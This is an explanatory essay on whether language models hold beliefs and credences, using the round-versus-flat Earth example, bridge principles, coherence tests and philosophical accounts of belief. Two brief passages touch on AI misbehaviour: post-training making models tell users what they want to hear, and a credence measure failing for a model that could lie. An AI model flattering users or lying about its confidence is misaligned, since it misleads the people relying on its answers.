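# Can a Language Model Believe Both That the Earth Is Round and That It Is Flat?

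## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, which they learn to do from enormous collections of human writing. Much of that writing conflicts. For example, most authors who mention the shape of the Earth treat it as round, but a few insist that it is flat. A model trained on both gives some probability to "the Earth is round" and some to "the Earth is flat". People sometimes conclude from this that the model believes both claims, one strongly and the other weakly.

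The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2025) uses the Earth example in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*. If the training text contains both claims, he argues, the model "will answer differently, depending on how it is cued". Brette writes about what a model knows, and he concludes that it cannot be consistent. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, an article about outdated facts in chatbots, describes a model that has learned two heights for one mountain as "believing both to be simultaneously true yet also contradictory". *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, an early forum post about OpenAI's GPT-3 model, leaves open whether the model believes nothing or everything. Its author compares the question to asking what a library believes, since a library can hold books by people who disagree without anyone accusing it of contradicting itself.

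### How a model turns text into probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the remaining steps. Each token has an ID number, which the model converts into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens that tend to appear in similar surroundings get similar embeddings. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them based on the surrounding text. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then rescales the scores into next-token probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

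*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that receives "New Orleans is in" and assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Even the probability of "banana" is above zero, because the rescaling leaves every token with some probability. The claim that a model gives a sentence "some probability" is therefore very weak, since it is true of any sentence.

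To generate text, the software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Keeling and Street use the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may give "David", and the second, with "David" now part of the text, may give "Fincher". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Long sentences therefore have very low probabilities whether or not they are true. A sentence of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014.

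Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland is 1,611 metres high according to a 2016 survey, but many websites still give the older figure of 1,622. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports how two OpenAI models completed the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". After producing "1,", the older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, gave "611" a probability of about 75% and "622" about 24%. For the later GPT-4o, the split was 99.3% to 0.7%, and in 500 runs it produced the new figure 494 times and the old one 6 times. When a sentence about having $1,622 in the bank was placed before the same prompt, GPT-4o gave "622" a probability of 67.9%, although the added sentence contained no information about the mountain. A model therefore has no single probability for a sentence, because the probability depends on the text that comes before it.

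Operators can also adjust the random choice of tokens with a setting called the temperature. *Generating the Next Token*, by uhasker, explains that a low temperature favours the most likely tokens even more, while a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct would then have answered 1,611 every time uhasker repeated the original prompt, even though the old figure still had a probability of 24%. How often a model outputs a sentence therefore depends partly on the temperature the operator has chosen.

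### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts how passages from books, news articles, code and web forums continue. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would give the real continuation a higher probability. *The persona selection model*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls a model that has only been through pre-training a "base model".

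A post-trained model has had further training to make it a useful assistant. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that got higher ratings. Developers hope that this makes models helpful and truthful, but Herrmann and Levinstein remark that it also makes them better at telling users what they want to hear. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a base and a post-trained version of one small model the same prompt, from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the prompt as a piece of text, because nothing in its training marked the prompt as one side of a conversation.

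If a base model is given the opening of a flat-Earth rant, "flat" is the right prediction, in the sense that it is probably what the rant's author wrote next. The forum post on GPT-3 made the same guess, that if school science texts and flat-Earth rants differ in style, the model will appear to have different beliefs about the Earth depending on which style it is completing. A post-trained model, however, has been pushed towards answers that raters approve of, so a high probability for "flat" would be a mistake when it is answering a plain question about the Earth's shape.

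*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) comes close to saying that a system built to predict text can have no view about the Earth. It holds that if models have any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein think this style of argument confuses a system's goal with the means by which it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their point leaves open whether any model does this.

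### Proposition, belief and credence

A proposition is the claim that a sentence expresses. It is true or false, and it can be worded in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. Much of the trouble with the claim about the Earth arises because next-token probabilities attach to wordings, whereas beliefs concern propositions.

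To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Belief in this sense is all-or-nothing. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* explains that a person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or withhold judgement. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. Some think it must be a stored representation that the mind can retrieve and use in reasoning, others a disposition to act and speak as though the proposition were true, and others a state with the right causes and effects. Most of these accounts link belief to action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is beer in it.

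Whether a language model has beliefs is a separate question from whether it has conscious experience, though people often confuse the two. In Jessica's (2026) satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker tries to present a study of decisions by language models, but the audience objects to "beliefs", then to "subjective distributions" because "subjective" suggests an experiencing person, and so on until the time runs out. One reader of the post objected that "belief" "implies a sort of consciousness that computers do not have".

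Most philosophical accounts of belief do not require conscious experience. Someone who is asleep still believes that the Earth is round, and people who are awake have only a few of their many beliefs in mind at any moment. Some philosophers disagree. Declan Smithies, for example, holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to, which would mean that a system without feelings could have no beliefs. The claim about the round and the flat Earth is about belief, so establishing or refuting it would not settle whether a model is conscious.

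A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers traditionally explain the scale with bets. If you would pay at most $0.75 for a ticket that returns $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, your credence that it is open is 0.75. But bets are an imperfect measure. Jackson cites a counterexample by the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no preferences, so no bet would reveal his confidence. Many philosophers now treat a credence as an ordinary mental state that can be vague or irrational.

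Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1.

### Contraries and contradictories

Here, "round" means roughly ball-shaped, because a flat disc also has a round outline and many flat-Earthers think the Earth is a flat disc. Under this definition, "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat" cannot both be true, but both would be false if the Earth were a cube.

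Logicians call such a pair contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) illustrates them with a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither. Contradictories cannot both be true and cannot both be false, as with "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting", or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat". Strictly speaking, round and flat are contraries, although Brette, as most people would, describes them as a proposition and "its contradiction".

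To be coherent, someone whose credence in "flat" is 0.05 must have a credence of 0.95 in "not flat". But their credences in "round" and "flat" only have to sum to 1 or less, because the Earth could have another shape. For example, a person could coherently have a credence of 0.9 in "round", 0.05 in "flat" and 0.05 in other shapes.

The two heights of Mount Bartle Frere are also contraries. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's probabilities for them add up to about 99%, and they could not have exceeded 100%, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 by construction. If those probabilities were credences, they would describe someone who is unsure which of the two heights is right. That is a consistent state of mind, and it is different from accepting both.

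Getting from contraries to an outright contradiction also takes an inference. "The Earth is flat" entails "the Earth is not round", but only someone who draws that inference ends up believing both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is not round".

### The argument in full

The argument from next-token probabilities to contradictory beliefs relies on five premises. If any of them is false, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, though a model might still hold contradictory beliefs for reasons unrelated to next-token probabilities.

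1. The model gives some probability to both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat". This is almost bound to be true, but the numbers shift with the preceding text, so there may be no such thing as *the* probability of either sentence.

2. These probabilities are the model's credences in the two propositions. They may instead reflect how people phrase things, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates with "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads", two outputs for a single event, and it would take a bridge principle, a rule that turns next-token probabilities into credences in propositions, to get from one to the other.

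3. A credence is a belief. A low credence may fall well short of whatever degree of confidence belief requires.

4. The model is a believer. It may have no beliefs about the world at all, although Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs.

5. The same believer holds both beliefs. The two sentences may belong to different personas, characters whose ways of speaking the model produces, much as one novelist can write both an astronomer and a crank.

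6. Therefore the model believes contradictory claims. Even if all five premises are true, they deliver only a belief in "round" and a belief in "flat", and the believer may never have put the two together.

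## From word probabilities to degrees of confidence

The argument's second premise is that a model's probabilities are its credences, or degrees of confidence. If so, a model that gives "the Earth is flat" a low probability is slightly confident that the Earth is flat. But a next-token probability is an estimate of how a text continues, which depends on more than what is true. After "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is", a good model should give "flat" a high probability, and a person who is certain that the Earth is round would make the same prediction. After "The Earth is", the word "round" may get a low probability because writers often continue with other phrases, such as "the third planet from the Sun".

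### Two examples from older models

The Mount Bartle Frere tests date from around the start of 2025 and used models that are now long out of date. In these tests, a mention of $1,622 in a bank account led GPT-4o to favour the mountain's outdated height. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* also reports that the bank balance did not affect Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose answer described 1,622 metres as an older figure. But when the prompt asked for a table of Australian states with their areas and highest elevations, Gemini gave 1,622.

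If these probabilities were credences, GPT-4o's confidence about a mountain's height would depend on whether the prompt mentioned a bank balance. According to the article, GPT-4o had learned both heights, so a small change in the surrounding text could switch it from one to the other. That is a sensible account of a text predictor, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o's degree of confidence was the probability it gave with the bank balance in the prompt, the probability it gave without it, or neither.

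The second example has a right answer that anyone can work out. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) gave models an unfinished sentence in which Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and grabs one "with the color". The chance of red is 99 in 197, or about 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%.

When the sentence listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple, whatever the numbers of marbles. When white came first, it favoured the more numerous colour in 99 cases out of 100. None of the six models in the original study, all released in 2024, came closer to the correct probabilities than a baseline that assigned probabilities at random. Kensho later repeated the test on newer models, which have also since been superseded. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, always favoured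 the more numerous colour, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first one listed.

GPT-4o may have answered "red" without being nearly certain of it. A person asked to name one colour could reasonably say "red" every time while thinking the chances are about even. Post-training encourages models to commit to an answer, and Kensho found that much of the overconfidence appears after post-training. If GPT-4o was doing the same as this person, the 99.7% measures how reliably it picks "red" as its answer. This doesn't explain the order effects, though, since being first in a list is no reason to think a colour more likely.

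### Three ways to measure confidence

Keeling and Street distinguish three main ways researchers try to measure a model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the answer at face value. They can ask it 100 times who directed the film and put its confidence at about 95% if 95 of the answers are "David Fincher". Or they can ask whether the claim that Fincher directed it is true or false and read the output probability of "True".

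These methods can disagree. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. The model could give the album's name a probability of 80%, or it could give a probability of 100% to an answer that names the album and adds "I am 80% sure of it". In the second case, someone who looked only at the probability of the name would conclude that the model was certain. Hase and colleagues suspect that post-training leads models to express uncertainty in words instead of probabilities, but say that nobody can check this without knowing independently what the model knows.

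Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used all three methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They asked questions with and without accompanying evidence, some of it poor. One of the poor kinds reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. With this evidence, confidence rose slightly as measured by token probabilities and by repeated sampling, but the confidence the models stated in words did not change significantly. Whether the models treated a lucky guess as evidence therefore depended on the measure of confidence.

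The most natural way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model, but the number it gives is a random draw from several it could have given. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence. They also don't rely on such reports as evidence that models have credences at all, because models learn to imitate human language, including how people express confidence.

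More recent evidence better supports asking a model for its probabilities. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses, though it did much worse in weak models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a stricter check, which compares what a model states with what it does. Suppose a model states a probability of disease for each patient and also decides whom to treat. If its decisions help predict who is ill even after accounting for the stated probabilities, then they reflect information that those probabilities leave out, and no rational agent who believed those probabilities would have decided that way. Passing the check doesn't prove that the stated probabilities are the model's beliefs.

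### Bridge principles

The argument about the Earth starts from output probabilities, so it needs a bridge principle to turn them into credences. Keeling and Street consider three, and the second and third each fix a fault in the one before.

Suppose a model is asked "Is the Earth flat?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.004 and "no" a probability of 0.796. The remaining 0.2 is spread over every other way of beginning a reply.

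The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence in a proposition with the probability of "yes" after a question asking whether the proposition is true. In the example, the credence in "the Earth is flat" is 0.004. But a model can also agree by answering "sure" or "absolutely", and the principle leaves out the probability of those answers.

The additive bridge principle adds up the probabilities of "yes" and all its equivalents. But some probability always goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke". In the example, affirmation and denial together get only 0.8. The remaining 0.2 lowers the credence under the additive principle, even though it does not reflect doubt about the shape of the Earth.

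The normalised bridge principle therefore divides the total for affirmations by the combined total for affirmations and denials, which gives 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.796) = 0.005.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of this last principle, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Their formula is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here p is a proposition and cr(p) is the model's credence in it. After the question "Is it the case that p?", as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent to p, and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that dissent. Replies can be longer than one token, so "I couldn't agree more" counts as assent. Nobody can list every such reply, but Hofweber and colleagues suggest that "yes" and "no" alone may be a good enough approximation in practice. Its accuracy will vary from model to model.

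The formula gives a number for any proposition that can be phrased as a question, and it needs only the probabilities that the model already computes. But it assumes that the model answers sincerely. Hofweber and colleagues call what it measures "revealed belief" and accept that the formula would fail for a model that could lie.

### Objections to the bridge principles

Keeling and Street reject even the normalised principle. Besides "yes" and "no", a model can reply "probably", "perhaps" or "unlikely". These replies address the question, so there's no good reason to exclude them along with irrelevant words like "Basingstoke". But if "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, the model's uncertainty shows up both in the numbers and in the meaning of the words, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two.

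Hofweber and colleagues respond by leaving out replies that comment on the model's own certainty. They want to ask whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and that question would be partly circular if such replies helped to determine the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

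That is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but it works badly for "probably". Suppose we ask a model whether it will rain tomorrow, and it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "probably", 0.05 to "yes" and 0.001 to "no". The formula leaves out "probably" and gives a credence of 0.05 / 0.051, or about 0.98. A forecaster who nearly always answered "probably" would not be 98% sure of rain. This matters less for the shape of the Earth, because a model has little reason to hedge about it, but a bridge principle is supposed to work for every proposition.

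A further objection is that the probabilities depend on how the question is worded. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet models give different probabilities for "yes" after each. The Minimal Assent Connection uses one form of question, but Keeling and Street regard any such choice as arbitrary. One could average over many wordings, although someone would have to decide which wordings to include and explain why the average should be the model's credence. A model given a page of flat-Earth arguments before the question may also answer differently from one given no earlier text, and the formula doesn't determine which answer is the model's own.

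The probabilities also depend on the temperature, a number by which the software divides the tokens' scores before turning them into probabilities. If x is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to e^(x/T). So the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at temperature T is their ratio at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/T.

In the illustrative example, suppose that 0.004 is the probability of a single "yes" token and 0.796 is the probability of a single "no" token, both at temperature 1. Their ratio is about 0.00503, which gives a supposed credence in a flat Earth of 0.005 after normalising. At temperature 2 the ratio becomes the square root of that, about 0.0709, and the normalised credence becomes 0.0709 / 1.0709, or about 0.066. This is a thirteenfold increase, though nothing in the model has changed. At temperature 0.5 the credence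 would be about 0.000025, and at very high temperatures it would approach 0.5.

The method of picking tokens can distort the results of repeated sampling in the same way. Top-p sampling, a common method, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, p. If the threshold were 0.75, "no" alone would exceed it. The model would then answer "no" every time, and anyone counting its answers would conclude that it had no confidence in a flat Earth.

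Both problems have a fairly good reply. Training also uses a particular temperature, typically 1, and shapes the probabilities at that temperature. Researchers can use the same temperature and set the top-p threshold to 1, so that no token is excluded. Keeling and Street accept that this removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to expect a model's credences to show up in how often it gives each answer. They leave open that someone may find one.

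### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

We can check whether the numbers behave as coherent credences would. The Minimal Assent Connection doesn't guarantee that they will, because it takes the credence in "the Earth is flat" from one question and the credence in "the Earth is not flat" from another, and the two needn't sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues leave summing to 1 out of their definition of credence because they regard it as a requirement of rationality that a believer can fail to meet.

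Two standard arguments support the requirement. The first uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in "flat" and 0.6 in "not flat". They would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the Earth is flat, and another 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they are sure to lose 20 cents.

The other argument is about accuracy. Each credence is scored by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and the scores are added up. A lower total is more accurate. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not the Earth is flat, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are.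 Hofweber and colleagues hold that belief aims at truth, so they apply the argument only to models that developers have trained to be truthful.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why a model's numbers might break the rules of probability. The model's beliefs may themselves be incoherent, or the measuring method may fail to capture them accurately. Incoherence therefore doesn't show that a model lacks credences, and people are often incoherent too.

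Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. For example, they asked for the probability that a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy, cold, both rainy and cold, and rainy or cold. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). All four models were incoherent, though the larger ones less so, and their errors resembled those that people make. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms came out near zero, while those with extra plus terms came out too high.

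Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model's underlying probabilities are coherent and that each judgement it reports is pulled towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model reports 0.8 times its underlying probability plus 0.1. The extra 0.1s cancel when equal numbers of probabilities are added and subtracted, but each further probability added leaves an extra 0.1. A claim and its negation would still sum to 1, so checking that sum would not reveal the distortion. But the reported probabilities that the Earth is round, flat or some other shape would sum to 1.1. This explanation is a conjecture, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that random noise in the judgements would fit their data about as well.

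Freedman and Toni (2025) ran a larger test in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They collected 517 claims whose truth is unsettled and gave each a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They then asked seven models how confident they were in each statement, using 400 of the claims for most models and 100 for GPT-4o. A model's confidence in a claim and its confidence in the negation should add up to 100%. On average, the sum was off by more than 10 percentage points in 72% of cases, and for GPT-4o it was off by that much in 59%.

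A more specific claim can't be more probable than the claim it narrows down, but on average the models gave the more specific claim a lower probability only 58% of the time. This somewhat understates their consistency, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. Freedman and Toni also tried reading GPT-4o's confidence from its output probabilities, by averaging the numbers it might have given, weighted by how likely each was. This barely helped, and the model's confidence in a claim and in its negation still added up to a total more than 10 points away from 100% in 58% of cases.

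Frontier models have improved a great deal since then. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 0.7 chance of being careful, and its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. Then the report should be true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash gave the models written records from which to estimate such probabilities, and asked for each one in a separate conversation so that they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probability implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The models passed almost all the simple checks, such as whether their probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to 1.

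Three of the seven models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, remained substantially inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. Many of the questions were close to arithmetic exercises, which models that reason before answering can solve by calculation. Coherent answers to such questions are good evidence that a model can apply the probability rules, but weaker evidence that it has a stored degree of confidence about, say, the shape of the Earth.

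The results still depend heavily on how the probabilities are obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, departed from the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. The violation was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first-token probabilities, the method the bridge principles rely on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that models often broke the probability rules across separate conversations, while the stronger ones were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, where a model has access to its earlier answers.

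Coherent credences should also follow Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives. The evidence should raise the credence in a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways in which a model can take evidence into account and measures how far each departs from the theorem. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on practical tasks. Exact updating gives unreliable results when it starts from inaccurate probabilities, and the paper concludes that the models' probabilities describe the world poorly. It is therefore unclear which numbers are the model's credences, since those that follow the theorem are sometimes a worse guide to the world than those that don't.

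The results of all these tests are hard to interpret because real training text contradicts itself, so an incoherent model may be reasoning badly or may be predicting incoherent text well. Hase and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by training a language model from scratch on a partly artificial collection of text based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The text described an invented world in which, for example, a person's occupation might depend on where they had studied. Because the researchers controlled the text, they could calculate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign and compare them with the model's.

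Hofweber and colleagues summarise the results as follows. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the training text was, but when the researchers edited a fact, the model's other probabilities did not come close to changing as an ideal reasoner's would. Hofweber and colleagues take the first result as a sign that norms of rationality apply to the model to some extent. That result fits at least as well with the view that the probabilities measure the text. By their own account, a base model trained on sufficiently contradictory text could give both a claim and its negation more than 50%, and it would be doing what it was trained to do.

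## Why a low degree of confidence is not a belief

Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they regard the evidence as inconclusive. Suppose a model does have credences, with 0.98 in "the Earth is round", 0.005 in "the Earth is flat", and 0.015 in all other shapes combined. By the argument's third premise, the credence of 0.005 would be a belief that the Earth is flat.

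People don't ordinarily call a low degree of confidence a belief. People who buy a lottery ticket have a small credence that it will win, but few believe that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Keith Frankish, who is somewhat confident, but less than 50%, that it will rain tomorrow and doesn't believe that it will.

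### The Lockean thesis

The simplest way to connect belief with degree of confidence, or credence, is to say that believing a proposition is having a credence in it above some threshold. Richard Foley named this idea the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke. The name also covers the claim that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva uses the name only for the claim about rationality and calls the claim about what belief is the Threshold View. The argument about the Earth needs the Threshold View, because it concerns what a model believes rather than what it ought to believe.

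Silva finds little agreement about where the threshold lies, except that it is between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit makes sense because anyone whose credence in a claim is below 0.5 thinks the claim is more likely false than true. Some philosophers let the threshold rise with the stakes. A credence of 0.95 that a dish contains no nuts might then amount to belief when nobody at the table has a nut allergy, but not when somebody does.

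If belief requires a credence above some threshold of one half or more, a believer with coherent credences can't believe both that the Earth is round and that it is flat. The two claims can't both be true, so the credences in them add up to at most 1. If both were above the threshold, they would add up to more than 1. The same proof works for any two claims that can't both be true.

In the example, the model believes that the Earth is round at any threshold below 0.98. If its credences are coherent, the credence of 0.005 offered as evidence that it believes the Earth is flat implies a credence of 0.995 that the Earth is not flat.

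For "flat" to count as a belief, the threshold would have to be below 0.005. If it were 0.004, someone about to toss a fair coin seven times would believe that all seven tosses will come up heads, which has a probability of 1/128, or about 0.008. They would also believe in each of the other 127 possible sequences, including all tails. Nobody could be undecided about anything, because a person with any credence between 0.004 and 0.996 in a claim would believe both the claim and its negation. The model would believe both that the Earth is round and that it is flat, but nearly all uncertainty, in people as well as machines, would also count as contradictory belief.

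Some philosophers think that belief requires little confidence. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something only requires thinking it likely. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes their reading of how people use the word "believe". Holguín, in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, goes further than *Belief is weak* and argues that to think something is, roughly, to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. A spectator at a race with twenty horses could then rationally think that the favourite will win while having a credence of only 0.1 that it will. Even on this account, which is the most favourable to low-credence beliefs, a model with a credence of 0.98 in "round" would not think that the Earth is flat, because it would guess "round" if the question were what shape the Earth is.

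### How inconsistent beliefs can still arise

The proof assumes coherent credences. A believer with a credence of 0.6 in "round" and 0.55 in "flat" exceeds a threshold of one half for each, and so believes both on the Threshold View. Freedman and Toni and others found in tests that models' numbers are often incoherent, so this could happen. But if the threshold is high, the incoherence has to be large. At a threshold of 0.9, the two credences would have to add up to more than 1.8. Even at a threshold of one half, a model with a credence of 0.98 in "round" would need a credence above 0.5 in "flat", a hundred times what it is in the example.

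Coherent credences can also produce inconsistent beliefs when there are more than two claims. The standard case is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, the credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, a person who follows the Lockean thesis believes that ticket 1 will lose. The person believes the same about each of the other 99 tickets, and also believes that one of the tickets will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true, although any 100 of them could be. The same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

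David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose a careful author writes a book of 500 independent claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. The author believes every claim, but the probability that all 500 are true is 0.99^500, or about 0.007. The author is therefore about 99.3% confident that the book contains at least one mistake, and may say so in the preface.

If n claims can't all be true, the average credence in them is at most (n − 1)/n. At least one of the claims is false whatever the world is like, so the expected number of false claims is at least 1. The probability that a claim is false is 1 minus the credence in it, so the expected number of false claims is n minus the sum of the credences. The credences therefore sum to at most n − 1, which gives the limit on their average. For two claims the limit is one half, as proved above. With a threshold of 0.9, an inconsistent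 collection in which every claim passes must have at least 11 claims, and with a threshold of 0.95 it must have at least 21.

So a model with coherent credences about thousands of things might well have an inconsistent collection of beliefs, as would any well-read person who admits to being fallible. But neither would believe two claims that contradict each other. The lottery produces an outright contradiction only if one joins the 100 beliefs into a single belief that every ticket will lose, which has a credence of zero. Kyburg concluded that rational people don't have to believe the conjunction of everything they believe separately. Silva gives a reason to agree. Twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have only about a 28% chance of all being true, and it would be odd if rationality required someone to believe something that was probably false.

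Philosophers who reject Kyburg's conclusion can say that the author believes each claim in the book and must also believe their conjunction, but then the author believes something with a credence of 0.007. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* describes a version of the Lockean thesis that permits this, on which high credence is sufficient but not necessary for rational belief. The book example is therefore a serious argument that a belief can come with a very low credence. But the author believes the whole book because each claim in it is well supported, not because the credence is low. The model has no similar basis for believing that the Earth is flat, since that doesn't follow from other things it is confident of.

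### Other accounts of belief

Identifying belief with a credence of 1 avoids both paradoxes. Nobody is certain that a particular ticket will lose, so nobody believes it. On this account, the model in the example believes neither that the Earth is round nor that it is flat, though it has a high credence that the Earth is round. But people seem to believe many things without being certain of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States. If their credence were 1, they should accept a bet that pays a dollar if they are right and costs a million dollars if they are wrong.

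Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory doesn't require certainty for belief, but it still keeps rational beliefs consistent. A rational person believes a claim exactly when their credence in it would stay above a threshold of at least one half if they learned anything they don't already believe is false. Suppose someone in the 100-ticket lottery believes that ticket 1 will lose. They must think some other ticket might win, say ticket 2. If they learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, their credence that ticket 1 would lose would fall to exactly one half. That isn't above the threshold, so the theory rules out the belief, and the same reasoning rules out believing that any other ticket will lose.

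If the only possibilities are round, flat and other, the model's credence in "round" is stable. Evidence compatible with a round Earth can rule out other shapes, but it can't lower that credence below 0.98. The credence in "flat" is too low to meet Leitgeb's condition even before the model learns anything. Leitgeb proved that beliefs that meet this condition are always consistent with one another, provided the person doesn't believe an outright contradiction. His theory therefore never allows a rational believer to accept both claims about the Earth.

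Under this theory, whether the model believes that the Earth is round depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we divide "round" into 1,000 equally likely circumferences, each has a credence of 0.00098. If the model then learns that the Earth is either flat or round with one particular circumference, its credence in "round" falls to 0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.005), or about 0.16, so it no longer counts as believing that the Earth is round. Leitgeb can reply that we should use the division relevant to the question, and nobody asking about the Earth's shape cares about exact circumferences.

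But some cases don't depend on an odd division. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin describe a doctor who thinks her patient has a probability of 1/2 of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 of surviving exactly two, 1/8 of surviving exactly three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% confident that he won't survive the year. On Leitgeb's theory, she can't believe that, or believe in any other limit on how long he will live. For any such limit, if she learned that he would live at least that long, her credence in the limit would drop to one half.

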